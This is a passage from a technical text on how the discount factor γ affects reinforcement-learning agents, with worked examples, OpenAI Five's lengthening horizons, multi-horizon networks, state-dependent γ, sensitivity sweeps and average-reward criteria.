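They also changed the cart-and-pole task so that the cart received a reward of 0.5 per step in a safe zone in the middle, 1.25 in a high-reward zone on one side and −0.25 anywhere else. The high-reward zone stayed in place under two of the four inputs, but under the other two it had a 90% chance of switching sides at every step. The agents planned as if it never moved, using γ between 0.92 and 0.99.

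A higher γ did better when the reward zone stayed still, because the agent had to give up some reward at first to reach it. When the zone kept moving, planning far ahead sometimes did very poorly. This supports adapting the horizon to the input, as Lefebvre and Durand suggest, since a single low γ would lose the gains in the predictable cases.

More records of the cart's movements couldn't have corrected the agents' mistaken forecast. In the long run, each side is the pay zone half the time, so staying on one side earns an average of (1.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0.5 per step, the same as staying in the safe zone in the middle. An agent with an accurate forecast would therefore have little reason to leave the middle, even at γ = 0.99. Correcting the forecast would prevent the mistake without shortening the horizon.

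### When effects last and data are scarce

This trade-off is harder when actions have lasting effects, as in the trial of road surfaces. Suppose the agency's goal corresponds to γₑ = 0.99, and the more expensive surface has a true 70% chance of being sound, compared with 50% for the standard surface. The more expensive surface is then worth 0.2 × 99 − 1 = 18.8 more. The table shows how often the agency buys it after trying each surface on ten roads.

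| Training γ | Lead needed in the trial | Buys it if the surfaces are equally good | Buys it if it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 roads | 13% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 2 roads | 25% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 1 road | 41% | 76% |

The agent loses 1 by making an unnecessary purchase and 18.8 by missing the improvement. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.8 reduces the average loss by 0.28 if the surfaces are equally good and increases it by 6.5 if the more expensive one is better. If these are the only two possibilities, the lower γ is worth using only when the first is at least 23 times as likely as the second.

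With more data, the lower γ becomes harder to justify. At γ = 0.8, the better surface brings extra savings of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, less than its extra cost. After testing each surface on a thousand roads, the agency would buy the better one about 1% of the time at γ = 0.8 and almost always at γ = 0.99.

When actions have lasting effects, training with a γ below the evaluation γ is therefore not always better, even if data are scarce. Lowering γ is a reasonable correction if the actions probably make little difference to the future. For a structural decision, the designer usually has good reason to think that the actions will affect the future substantially.

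Amit and colleagues' finding about slow processes complicates this. Roads change slowly, so a few years of records cover few of the conditions a road can be in, and estimates of lasting effects are noisy. That favours regularisation. But in their experiment on slow processes, Amit and colleagues measured the accuracy of value estimates for a fixed policy, so the results don't show whether a lower γ would have led to better decisions.

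### Improving the model instead

The most direct remedy is more data, especially about the actions whose effects are least certain. If the best horizon grows with the square root of the number of observations, extending it from 10 years to 30 takes about nine times as many. An agency that can't wait to collect that many from its own roads can use data from other agencies.

*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for an agent that faces a series of related tasks. The agent estimates each transition probability as a weighted average of its observed frequency in the current task and its average over earlier tasks. After t earlier tasks, the earlier average has a weight of about 1/(1 + σ²m(1 + 1/t)), where m is the number of observations per action in each state and σ measures how much the tasks differ. With σ = 0.1 and many earlier tasks, this weight falls from 91%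 at ten observations to 9% at 1,000.

Khetarpal and colleagues found that, in a small random process, giving more weight to accurate prior knowledge reduced the planning loss and raised the best γ. They used the true average over the tasks as the prior, which is the best case. A less accurate prior, such as wear rates from a city with a very different climate, could make the estimates worse.

Another remedy in offline learning is pessimism. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value, and the penalty grows with the estimate's uncertainty. Unlike a lower γ, the penalty reduces the value of a poorly tested action whether its benefits come early or late. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), pessimistic algorithms can do about as well as any policy that the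 data cover well. But if an agency has never built better drainage, its records don't cover that option, and a pessimistic agent may reject it even at γ = 0.99. The agency would need to try it on a few roads first to collect the missing data.

Other methods shorten the horizon only where the estimates are unreliable. *OPRIDE* (2026), which learns from people's preferences between examples of behaviour, lowers γ for the data points whose value estimates vary most. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao et al., 2019) sets the planning horizon for each state according to how large the model's errors become around it. Both methods may still ignore a lasting benefit where there is little data.

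A designer who lowers γ can use the data to choose its value. Jiang and colleagues did this by cross-validation. They divided the observations into three parts, built a model from two of them and planned in it with each candidate γ. They then scored the resulting policies at γₑ in a model built from the third part, and repeated this with each part held out in turn. For every amount of data they tested, the result was close to that of the best of three fixed values, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99.

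They warn that a small validation set can favour short-sighted policies, because a model built from few observations looks less random than the real process. Cross-validation also can't make up for events missing from the data. If bridges of a new type start to fail after 40 years and the records cover only ten, none of the three parts contains a failure, so a policy that neglects the bridges could score well at any γ.

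## Long games: lengthening the horizon and learning several at once

If the best γ rises with the amount of data, an agent that collects data as it trains can start with a short horizon and lengthen it. OpenAI did this in 2018 and 2019 with OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions.

### Raising γ in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times per game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. Many of its decisions, such as giving up gold to gain control of part of the map, helped it only later in the game.

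In its announcement of OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) described a training run in which γ rose from 0.998, a half-life of 46 seconds of game time, to 0.9997, a half-life of five minutes. These values correspond to effective horizons of about 67 seconds and seven and a half minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO, the algorithm OpenAI Five used, was half a second. OpenAI's researchers, like most in the field, had believed that horizons this long would need new kinds of algorithm.

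The training run for the agent that beat the champions began five days after the announcement. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that they raised the agent's horizon from 60 to 840 seconds of game time over ten months.

| Horizon in game time | Horizon in steps | γ | Weight of a reward 5 minutes away | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
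|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.9978 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| 180 seconds | 1,350 | 0.9993 | 0.19 | 0.0000003 |
| 360 seconds | 2,700 | 0.9996 | 0.43 | 0.0006 |
| 840 seconds | 6,300 | 0.99984 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Even at the longest horizon, a win after 45 minutes had only 4% of its full weight at the start of the game. The agent could still learn how to open a game because it also received smaller rewards along the way, such as those for collecting gold and killing enemy heroes. When OpenAI trained an earlier one-against-one agent on wins and losses alone, it learned about ten times more slowly and reached a lower skill level.

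Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several horizons. They scored each resulting agent by its win rate against the original agent, so the score didn't depend on γ. One agent stayed at 180 seconds, which showed how much of the improvement came from extra training alone. The win rate rose with the horizon up to the longest ones they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, but the gains became smaller.

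Results from a second agent, called Rerun, suggest that most of the benefit came from lengthening the horizon to 360 seconds. Rerun trained from scratch for two months in the final version of the game. Its horizon started at 180 seconds and, after about 20 days, began rising to 360 seconds. It never reached 840 seconds, yet Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of their games. Berner and colleagues conclude that the increase from 360 to 840 seconds was not important, although they expected Rerun to improve further with a longer horizon. The two agents also differed in other ways, since OpenAI Five had trained through many changes to the game and to its own network.

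OpenAI Five's style of play also changed over the ten months. Early on, it sought large fights and couldn't recover if it fell behind. Later, it avoided fights when behind and gathered resources instead. Both a longer horizon and ten months of practice would encourage this change, so it's unclear how much the horizon contributed.

### Why a short start can help

As in the ransomware experiment, a longer horizon adds noise from rewards that an action didn't affect. If the reward at every step contains independent noise of the same size, the variance of the return is proportional to 1/(1−γ²), which is about 225 for a 60-second horizon and 3,150 for an 840-second one. When an action affects rewards only within the next few seconds, that effect has almost the same value under both horizons, but the agent needs about 14 times as many trials to detect it with the longer one. Starting with a short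 horizon lets the agent learn these quick effects first.

OpenAI Five reduced the noise by using value estimates in place of most later rewards. It learned from segments of 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, and a value estimate at the end of each segment replaced the rewards from the rest of the game. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) notes that each update traced the network's memory back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, although games could last an hour. Information about later rewards therefore had to come mainly through the value estimates, which are inaccurate at the start of training. A higher γ gives these estimates more weight.

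The agent's behaviour also changes during training. While it still moves almost at random, the state of the game ten minutes after an action depends mostly on the random moves made in between. A value learned from that experience is soon out of date, because it was estimated for a policy that the agent no longer follows.

Raising γ also changes the scale of the values. A constant reward of 1 per step has a value of 1,350 at a horizon of 180 seconds and 2,700 at 360 seconds. In Rerun, Berner and colleagues spread each change of setting over one or two days, which gave the value estimates time to adjust.

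Starting with a short horizon can also teach an agent habits that later training has to undo. At the first fork, the best action changes twice as γ rises, and an agent that has stopped trying the other branch may miss both changes. Berner and colleagues lengthened Rerun's horizon about two weeks before they reduced its bonus for varied actions, so it was still exploring when the horizon grew. Their comparison of horizons started from an agent that was already skilled, so we can't tell from it whether a long horizon from the first day would have done worse.

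### What Atari agents attend to

The discount factor also affects which parts of the screen an agent responds to. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents on six Atari games with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9999. The agents' settings differed only in γ and the random seed. To find what an agent attended to, they blurred one small area of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. They then compared the resulting maps with a model of where expert human players look.

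In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to avoid enemies and eventually runs out of oxygen. Agents with γ = 0.9 attended to an enemy approaching from the left, as people did. With γ = 0.99 or 0.9999, they attended to the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen, which matters later but was less urgent at that moment. The agents with γ = 0.9 scored 15% more than those with γ = 0.99 in Seaquest and 18% more in Ms. Pac-Man.

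Guo and colleagues describe a similar shift in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, although they label the game Ms. Pac-Man in the caption of their example. The agent attended mainly to the ball at γ = 0.9, to both the ball and the number of lives left at 0.99, and to the number of lives left at 0.9999.

These maps are good evidence that γ affects what an agent learns to notice, because the training was otherwise the same. They are weaker evidence that attention caused the difference in scores, because a high γ also makes value estimates noisier, which could worsen both attention and play. Guo and colleagues warn that such maps are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, and recommend testing each explanation by changing the objects on the screen. The human comparison is also limited, because a player can keep the oxygen level in mind without looking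 at it.

γ = 0.9 gave the highest average score across the six games, although 0.99 was best in most of them. Agents with γ = 0.9999 played poorly. They had stopped improving after 200 million samples, so the problem wasn't simply too little training.

Surprisingly, a horizon of 10,000 steps failed for the Atari agents, while a similar horizon of 6,300 steps worked for OpenAI Five. The Atari agents learned from 200 million samples, which would fill only about 200 of the more than one million batches that Rerun learned from. They also used their long horizon from the start, while OpenAI Five reached its horizon gradually. Either difference could explain the contrast in results.

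### Several horizons in one network

A good Seaquest player has to watch both the enemies and the oxygen supply. Fedus and colleagues needed values for many discount factors to build their hyperbolic agent, so they trained a single network to estimate all the values.

The lower layers of the network turn the screen into a set of features. A small output layer, or head, for each γ uses these features to estimate the value of every action at that γ. After each step, all the heads receive the same reward, and each moves its estimate towards that reward plus its own γ times its own estimate for the next state. The errors from every head also adjust the shared features, which therefore have to be useful for both short and long horizons. The heads are small, so adding another horizon takes little extra computation.

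The agent can act on one head or on a weighted average of them. If all the heads estimate values for the same policy, averaging their values is the same as averaging the weights the heads apply to each reward. An even average of γ^(kt) over every γ between 0 and 1 equals 1/(1+kt), the hyperbolic weight that follows from an uncertain hazard rate. Fedus and colleagues approximated this average with a limited number of heads.

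They added the heads to Rainbow, an improved version of deep Q-learning, and tested the hyperbolic agent on 19 Atari games with three runs each. It beat the original Rainbow on 14. The agent did about as well when it acted on ordinary discounted values, so the gain seems to come from learning several horizons, not from acting on a mixture of them.

Acting on a mixture can also make plans inconsistent. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to heads with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, and can take either a reward of 10 or a reward of 10.4 one step later. If the first reward is available now, the mixture values the second at 10.4 × 0.945, or about 9.8, so the agent takes the 10. If the same choice is 50 steps away, the head with γ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to either reward, so the head with γ = 0.99 dominates and the agent plans to wait for the 10.4. When the 10 becomes available, the agent takes it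 instead. With either discount factor alone, the agent would make the same choice at any distance, taking the 10 with γ = 0.9 and waiting with γ = 0.99.

### A discount factor for each state

Another way to use several horizons is to let γ depend on the state. The weight of a later reward is then the product of the discount factors along the way:

return = r₀ + γ(s₀)r₁ + γ(s₀)γ(s₁)r₂ + …

Plans stay consistent because the return from each state is still its reward plus γ(s) times the return from the next state. A state with a low γ reduces the weight of all later rewards.

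Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, trained a small neural network to choose γ(s) between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state, which allows horizons from about 10 to 1,000 steps. The difficulty is deciding what this network should learn from. An obvious choice is to reduce the error in the Bellman equation:

error = r + γ(s) × value of the next state − value of this state

But the network can reduce this error by lowering γ, without learning which states need a long horizon. With a reward of 1 at every step, the value of a state is 1,000 at γ = 0.999 and 10 at γ = 0.9, so a 1% error in the estimate falls from 10 to 0.1.

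Wang and colleagues observed this collapse in a simulated task in which a robot moves to goals while avoiding hazards. When the network was trained to reduce the squared error, it gave nearly every state a discount factor of about 0.911 (the standard deviation across states was 0.0014). When they also removed the penalties that discouraged extreme values, γ settled at the minimum of 0.9 in every state.

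To solve this, they calculate a second estimate of the return from the next five rewards and the estimated value of the state that follows, using a separate reference discount factor. The network then sets γ(s) so that the reward plus γ(s) times the next state's value matches this second estimate. Lowering γ(s) no longer reduces the error automatically, because the second estimate doesn't depend on it directly. With this method, γ averaged 0.971 in the robot task, with a standard deviation across states of 0.022, about 15 times as large as before.

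For example, suppose the reference discount factor is 0.98, each of the next five rewards is 1, and the estimated value of the next state is 50. If the estimated value after five steps is also 50, the five-step return is 50, and the network learns γ(s) = (50 − 1)/50 = 0.98. If the value after five steps is only 47, the return is 47.3, and γ(s) falls to about 0.93 because the next state's estimate was too high. If the values were already exact for the reference discount factor, the network would learn 0.98 in every state. The learned γ(s) therefore measures how far to trust the next estimate, which can be useful but isn't the same as how far ahead a decision matters.

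Wang and colleagues compared the learned γ with a fixed γ of 0.99, using both PPO and SAC. SAC learns from stored experience and encourages varied actions. The table gives average rewards over five runs.

| Task | SAC, fixed γ | SAC, learned γ(s) | PPO, fixed γ | PPO, learned γ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding hazards | 27.8 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| Humanoid robot | 5,371 | 6,908 | 412 | 477 |
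| Four-legged robot | 3,101 | 4,130 | 990 | 1,172 |

With SAC, the average cost of entering hazards fell from 52.5 to 29.4, but results varied widely between runs. On the humanoid task, a simpler rule that adjusted one γ for all states according to uncertainty earned 6,606, achieving about 80% of the improvement over the fixed γ. State-by-state adjustment may therefore account for less of the gain there than the table suggests. However, Wang and colleagues also tried fixing γ at the average their network had learned, which did worse than letting it vary.

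Wang and colleagues also tested the SAC version for four weeks in a coupon recommendation system at JD Logistics, with about a million users split evenly between a fixed and a learned γ. Users in the learned-γ group placed more orders on the recommended offers, a difference they report as statistically significant. The two groups received almost the same total discount relative to sales, so larger coupons don't explain the difference.

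### Selecting horizons while learning

An agent may also move between tasks that need different horizons. Samiei and colleagues tested this with three tasks in a grid world, each worth up to 40 points. The first is the gathering task from their earlier experiment, where the best horizons were 16 to 32 steps. In the second, the agent must reach a goal worth 40 while avoiding 40 lava cells that each take away 0.1. Horizons from 32 to 512 steps work well there. The third has eight small rewards of 0.5 and a jackpot of 36 that disappears after 2,116 steps. Its best horizon is 128 steps, because the agent has to go to the jackpot before collecting the nearby rewards.

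The agent keeps a separate table of values for each discount factor, and all the tables learn from the same experience. A gate gives each table a weight that depends on the state, and the agent acts on the weighted average. The gate learns by comparing this average with a target, which is the reward plus the average value at the next state, without discounting. If the average is below the target, the gate shifts weight towards tables with higher values. For example, if two equally weighted tables predict 4 and 12 and the target is 10, the average of 8 is too low and the second table gains weight.

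The agent trained on each task for 4,000 episodes before moving to the next. Across ten runs, it finished with 36 to 40 points on every task, about as many as an agent using the best single γ for that task. It always collected the jackpot but was less reliable at collecting the eight small rewards afterwards.

The gate was less accurate on the third task than on the first two. In the nine runs for which Samiei and colleagues describe its choice, it favoured one of the three best discount factors in four and a worse one in five. In some of those five, the agent still collected the jackpot when an agent using only the favoured γ could not, so the mixture did more than select a single good horizon.

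On the first task, the gate favoured discount factors between 0.5 and 0.969. If the tables were exact, its undiscounted comparison would tend to favour higher values, since all the rewards are positive. The long-horizon tables were probably inaccurate because they recorded the agent's position and direction but not which rewards it had already taken, so their values were the same whether an area was full or empty. As with the merged states in Lefebvre and Durand's experiment, missing information can make a shorter horizon work better.

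The method removes the need to choose one γ in advance, but Samiei and colleagues still set a different starting learning rate for each task by hand and reset both the learning rate and the amount of exploration at every task switch. An agent that had to detect the switches itself would face a harder problem.

### When the policy exploits the mixture

Training can optimize how an agent combines horizons. *Representation over Routing* (2026) examines this using PPO with several discount factors in LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The paper describes two ways that mixing the discount factors failed.

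The first failure occurs when the same training signal adjusts both the actions and the mixing weights. PPO makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning it turned out better than expected. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 over a short horizon and −1 over a long one. With equal weights, the average is 0.5. Moving 90% of the weight to the short horizon raises the average to 1.7 without changing how the spacecraft flies. Training can therefore appear to progress by changing the weights instead of improving the landing.

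The second failure occurs when the agent gives more weight to horizons with less uncertain estimates. Near rewards are almost always easier to predict, so this seemingly cautious weighting favors short horizons. If the noise at each step is independent and has a variance of 1, the return has a variance of about 1.3 at γ = 0.5 and 500 at γ = 0.999. Weighting these two horizons by inverse variance puts 99.7% of the weight on the short one. In the experiments, this kind of weighting made the agent permanently short-sighted.

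A short-sighted agent in LunarLander tends to hover, because hovering avoids an immediate crash and the agent gives little weight to the later reward for landing. *Representation over Routing* proposes letting the value network learn several horizons but updating the policy using only the long-horizon advantage. It reports that this agent reliably solved the game across several runs, whereas agents with one horizon got stuck hovering. LunarLander is a single small task, but the result agrees with Fedus and colleagues' finding on Atari that learning several horizons helped even when the agent didn't act on a mixture of them.

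### Two discount factors in one system

The rule of thumb would give structural and security decisions different discount factors. If one system makes both kinds of decision, the part with a low γ may undo changes for which the part with a high γ gave up short-term reward.

Suppose that dividing a company's network into separate zones costs 20 and saves 1 per step from the next step on, because intruders can reach fewer machines. The structural part has γ = 0.99, so it values the savings at 99 and builds the zones. The security part has γ = 0.9, so it values the same savings at 9. It can reconnect the zones to repair all the machines at once, which is worth 12 immediately, so it removes the zones one step after they are built. The structural part then builds them again for another 20.

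| Discount factors in the system | What happens | Total, discounted at 0.9 | Total, discounted at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for both parts | The system never builds the zones | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 for both parts | The system builds the zones once and keeps them | −11 | 79 |
| 0.99 for structure, 0.9 for security | The system keeps building and removing the zones | −44 | −358 |

The system with two discount factors does worse than either of the others, whichever γ we use to evaluate it, because one of its discount factors is below both switching values and the other is above both. Removing the zones is worthwhile only if γ is below 12/13, or about 0.923, and building them is worthwhile only if γ is above 20/21, or about 0.952. With discount factors of 0.96 and 0.99, the parts would choose consistently.

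The cycle continues only if the structural part's values assume that the zones will last. In standard Q-learning, each set of values assumes that the agent will always choose the actions those values rank highest from then on, so one part's values may never account for the other part's interference. If the structural part learns from what the whole system does, as Samiei and colleagues' tables do, its values will reflect that the zones last one step, and it will stop building them. The company then avoids the repeated cost but loses an improvement worth 79 at γ = 0.99.

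Making γ depend on the state would prevent the cycle, but it would also shorten the structural part's horizon. If the two parts take turns and γ alternates between 0.9 and 0.99, the permanent saving is worth about 16 when the security part decides and 17 when the structural part does. The system wouldn't remove existing zones for a gain of 12, but it also wouldn't build new ones for 20. The steps with γ = 0.9 discount every later reward, including rewards that have nothing to do with security.

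Separate discount factors are safer when the decisions affect different things and don't compete for money. If the two parts shared a budget, ranking projects by estimated value would favour the structural part by eleven to one, because the same permanent saving would be valued at 99 in the structural part and 9 in the other. Fard and Yuan could rank thousands of road repairs by learned value because all the repairs were valued with the same γ.

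Two parts that act at different speeds need different discount factors per step to discount the same stretch of time equally. For example, a daily γ of 0.99 corresponds to about 0.999993 per minute.

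## Sensitivity analysis: finding where the decision changes

A sensitivity analysis involves solving the problem at many values of γ to find the switching values, where the policy changes. A designer who can't decide between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 can use either one if both lead to the same policy. Two parts of a system can also use different discount factors without undoing each other's work if no switching value lies between them.

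### Three plans

Suppose an agent has to choose one of three plans. The quick plan pays 10 now. The medium plan pays 3 per step for ten steps, beginning with the next step. The long plan costs 20 now and then pays 1 per step forever. The quick plan is worth 10 at any γ, and the values of the other two are

medium plan: 3γ(1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ)

long plan: γ/(1 − γ) − 20

| Effective horizon | γ | Quick plan | Medium plan | Long plan | Best |
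|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.5 | 10 | 3.0 | −19 | Quick |
| 5 steps | 0.8 | 10 | 10.7 | −16 | Medium |
| 10 steps | 0.9 | 10 | 17.6 | −11 | Medium |
| 20 steps | 0.95 | 10 | 22.9 | −1 | Medium |
| 50 steps | 0.98 | 10 | 26.9 | 29 | Long |
| 100 steps | 0.99 | 10 | 28.4 | 79 | Long |

The best plan changes at γ ≈ 0.79, a horizon of just under 5 steps, and again at γ ≈ 0.98, a horizon of about 48 steps. An agent with γ = 0.97 therefore chooses the same plan as one with γ = 0.80 but a different plan from one with γ = 0.99, even though 0.97 is much closer to 0.99.

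Some crossings don't change the decision, because a third plan beats both of the plans that cross. The long plan overtakes the quick plan at γ = 30/31, or about 0.968, but the medium plan is worth about 25 there, more than either. A designer who forgot the medium plan would choose the long plan at γ = 0.97 and get a value of 12 instead of 25.

### Running the sweep

Before starting, the designer has to fix the length of a step, because every switching value depends on it. The designer also has to choose one criterion for evaluating all the resulting policies, such as total reward over a year or total reward discounted at an official rate.

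The next step is to choose horizons evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, for example by doubling from 1 step to 1,024, which takes 11 values. Evenly spaced discount factors work badly. With γ = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, the longest horizon is only 10 steps, and the agent never chooses the long plan. The road-maintenance sweep had a similar gap between a ten-year horizon and no discounting.

At each horizon, the designer records which policy the agent chooses. For a large problem, this could mean listing the agent's actions in a fixed set of test states. In the three-plan example, repeatedly doubling the horizon shows that the agent switches plans between 4 and 8 steps and again between 32 and 64. The designer can narrow the second range to between 45 and 54 steps by testing 45, where the agent still chooses the medium plan, and then 54, where it chooses the long plan.

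It also helps to record the best policy's lead over the second best at each horizon. A sweep can miss a policy that is best only between two tested horizons, as at the fork where the preference reverses twice. If the lead shrinks and then grows again, testing more values in between is worthwhile.

If the agent learns from samples, the designer should repeat each run with several random seeds. Suppose the agent's estimate of the difference between the long and medium plans has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. At γ = 0.98, the long plan leads by only 2.1, so about 24% of runs would choose the medium plan. At γ = 0.99, it leads by 51, and almost none would. Disagreement between seeds only within a narrow range of γ therefore suggests that the decision switches nearby. If seeds still disagree at much higher values, learning has probably become unstable.

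### Scores from different discount factors

Discounted training scores are on different scales when agents use different discount factors, as with Zhou and colleagues' network defenders. The medium plan scores 10.7 at γ = 0.8 and 28.4 at γ = 0.99, even though its rewards are the same.

The designer has to score policies learned with different discount factors by the same evaluation criterion, because rescaling their discounted scores doesn't make them comparable. Multiplying a discounted score by 1−γ turns it into a weighted average reward per step, but the medium plan's score then falls from 2.1 at γ = 0.8 to 0.28 at γ = 0.99, which makes the same plan look worse.

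An exception is when γ represents the chance that the situation continues. The discounted score is then the expected total reward, so scores from different hazard rates are in the same units and can be averaged. If the hazard rate is equally likely to be 3% or 1% per step, the medium plan averages (25.5 + 28.4)/2, or about 27, and the long plan averages (12.3 + 79)/2, or about 46. The long plan is then better, although it would be worse if the rate were known to be 3%.

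### The last switching value

In the three-plan example, the long plan is best at every γ above 0.98. This last value at which the best plan changes is called the Blackwell discount factor, after David Blackwell. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the idea to his 1962 proof that every finite problem has a policy that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. In 1966, Smallwood showed that the range from 0 to 1 divides into a finite number of intervals, each with a single policy that is optimal throughout.

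The number is finite because the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. For example, the long plan's value is (21γ − 20)/(1 − γ). Two such ratios are equal either everywhere or at only finitely many values of γ. A finite problem also has finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, and for each γ, at least one of them is optimal.

In *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Denis (2019) calls any γ below the Blackwell discount factor myopic. This definition is broader than the usual one and makes γ = 0.97 myopic in the three-plan example, despite its horizon of 33 steps. Denis also shows that the Blackwell discount factor can be hard to guess. In his example, an agent can stay where it is for a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step.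 Staying is worth ε/(1−γ) and walking is worth γ^H/(1−γ), so the agent should walk if γ is above ε^(1/H). The table shows this switching value for ε = 0.01.

| Distance to the better place | Switching value | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.63 | 2.7 steps |
| 100 steps | 0.955 | 22 steps |
| 1,000 steps | 0.9954 | 218 steps |
| 10,000 steps | 0.99954 | 2,172 steps |

At long distances, sweeping over horizons works better than picking values of γ between 0 and 1. The required horizon grows in proportion to the distance, so making the distance ten times longer adds only three or four doublings to the sweep. Denis concludes that choosing γ becomes arbitrarily hard as the distance grows, because the width of the range of suitable values shrinks towards zero, but that applies to picking γ directly.

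Knowing when to stop the sweep is harder. A sweep of the three plans that ended at a horizon of 32 steps would show that the medium plan is best at 8, 16 and 32, and the designer might conclude that longer horizons would not change the choice. The rising value of the long plan would be a warning, but an agent that had never tried that plan would have no estimate of its value. Dewanto and Gallagher add that the Blackwell discount factor is difficult to find even when the designer knows every reward and probability, and that it differs between versions of the same task.

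Denis points out that even a γ above the Blackwell discount factor doesn't guarantee the right policy, because the competing values may be very close. At a distance of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.996, walking is worth 4.5 and staying 2.5, while the largest possible value is 250. An algorithm whose error is at most 1% of that maximum could still choose to stay, and would then earn a hundredth of the reward per step it could have earned.

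### A critical value of 0.83

Dewanto and Gallagher looked for the critical value in an experiment with Q-learning. Their agents had to cross a 25-by-25 grid in which moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. It then started again without penalty, so the task never ended. Dewanto and Gallagher trained agents with different discount factors and judged them all by their average reward per step.

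The critical value of γ was about 0.83, which corresponds to a horizon of about six steps. Agents with a lower γ settled on worse policies, while agents with a higher γ took longer to reach the best average. A six-step horizon was therefore enough to cross the grid, even though its opposite corners are 48 moves apart.

However, 0.83 may not be a true switching value. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The rewards then become 0 for an ordinary move, 2 for reaching the goal and 1 for starting again. If moves never went wrong, the shortest path would be optimal at every γ above 0, because reaching the goal sooner would be better.

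The discount factor does affect how much a mistake lowers the discounted return. Wasting a step 40 moves from the goal lowers it by about 0.0003 at γ = 0.83 but by only about two trillionths at γ = 0.5, which is far too little for an agent to detect in noisy samples. The random moves could create some real switching values, but the experiment probably measured, at least in part, the lowest γ at which Q-learning could still distinguish good paths from bad ones.

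As in the ransomware experiment, a γ extremely close to 1 can hide differences, because the values grow while the gaps between them may not. At γ = 0.999999, raising the long plan's cost from 20 to 25 lowers its value by only about five parts in a million. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore recommend a γ above the Blackwell discount factor but not too close to 1, with the upper limit depending on the precision of the computation.

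### Average reward

As γ approaches 1, the value of a policy in a task that never ends approaches

average reward per step/(1−γ) + a constant

For the long plan, this is 1/(1−γ) − 21. The medium plan's payments stop, so its average reward is 0, and its constant is 30. When γ is close enough to 1, the average-reward term outweighs any difference between the constants, so the policy with the highest average reward is best. The designer could then maximize average reward directly, without γ.

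An average-reward version of Q-learning keeps an estimate g of the average reward per step. It moves the value of an action towards the reward minus g, plus the value of the best action in the next state. The values measure how much more reward than average the agent can expect to collect from each state, and they stay finite without discounting.

Dewanto and Gallagher tried this on two episodic tasks, linking the end of each episode to the start of the next. The average-reward agents matched the final performance of agents that maximized total reward, and reached it faster. The comparison doesn't show whether they would also beat an agent with a well-chosen γ below 1.

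Abhishek Naik, Richard Sutton and colleagues make a stronger case against γ in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019). They argue that researchers should maximize average reward in continuing tasks, which have no end, when the agent uses function approximation such as a neural network. An agent that stores a separate value for every state can have one policy that is best in all of them. But a neural network shares its parameters between states, so improving its choices in one state can worsen them in another. The designer then has to decide how much each state counts before ranking policies.

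The choice of γ does not affect how policies rank if each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it in the long run, which is a natural choice of weights. With these weights, a policy's discounted score equals its average reward divided by 1−γ, so changing γ scales every policy's score by the same factor. Suppose a policy alternates between rewards of 2 and 0, for an average of 1. At γ = 0.5, its value is 2.67 just before a reward of 2 and 1.33 just before a reward of 0, for an average of 2. At γ = 0.9, the values are 10.5 and 9.5, for an average of 10. Both averages equal 1/(1−γ).

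This happens because each reward counts once as an immediate reward, once as a reward one step away, and so on, so its total weight is 1 + γ + γ² + … no matter when it arrives. The discount factor can still affect how the agent learns, but it no longer affects the goal.

The argument is less convincing if the starting point matters. A road agency starts with its roads in their present condition and has no reason to weight that condition by how often the roads will return to it. If the agency scores policies from that condition alone, γ affects the ranking again. Dewanto and Gallagher also accept that γ belongs in the problem if money loses value over time or if something outside the agent's control may end the task. With a 3% chance of ending at each step, the medium plan is worth twice as much as the long plan, but maximizing the average would select the long plan.

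The average is also unaffected by any loss that happens only a limited number of times. If the long plan's loss were 20,000 instead of 20, its average reward would still be 1. A road agency could close half its network for ten years without lowering its long-run average, if the network eventually recovered. Dewanto and Gallagher describe stricter criteria that use early rewards to choose between policies with equal averages. These would rank the medium plan above the quick one, but would still rank the long plan first with a loss of 20,000.

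In network defence, average reward may not distinguish between policies. If an intruder eventually destroys the network under every policy and rewards then stop, every policy has an average reward of zero, whether the network survives for a day or for ten years.

### A sharp change without learning

An agent's behaviour can change with γ either because a different policy has become optimal or because the agent has failed to learn the optimal one. In the ransomware sweep, the optimal policy was the same at every γ, so all the differences came from learning. The planning-loss bound also gives a reason to expect more errors at a high γ when an agent has little data.

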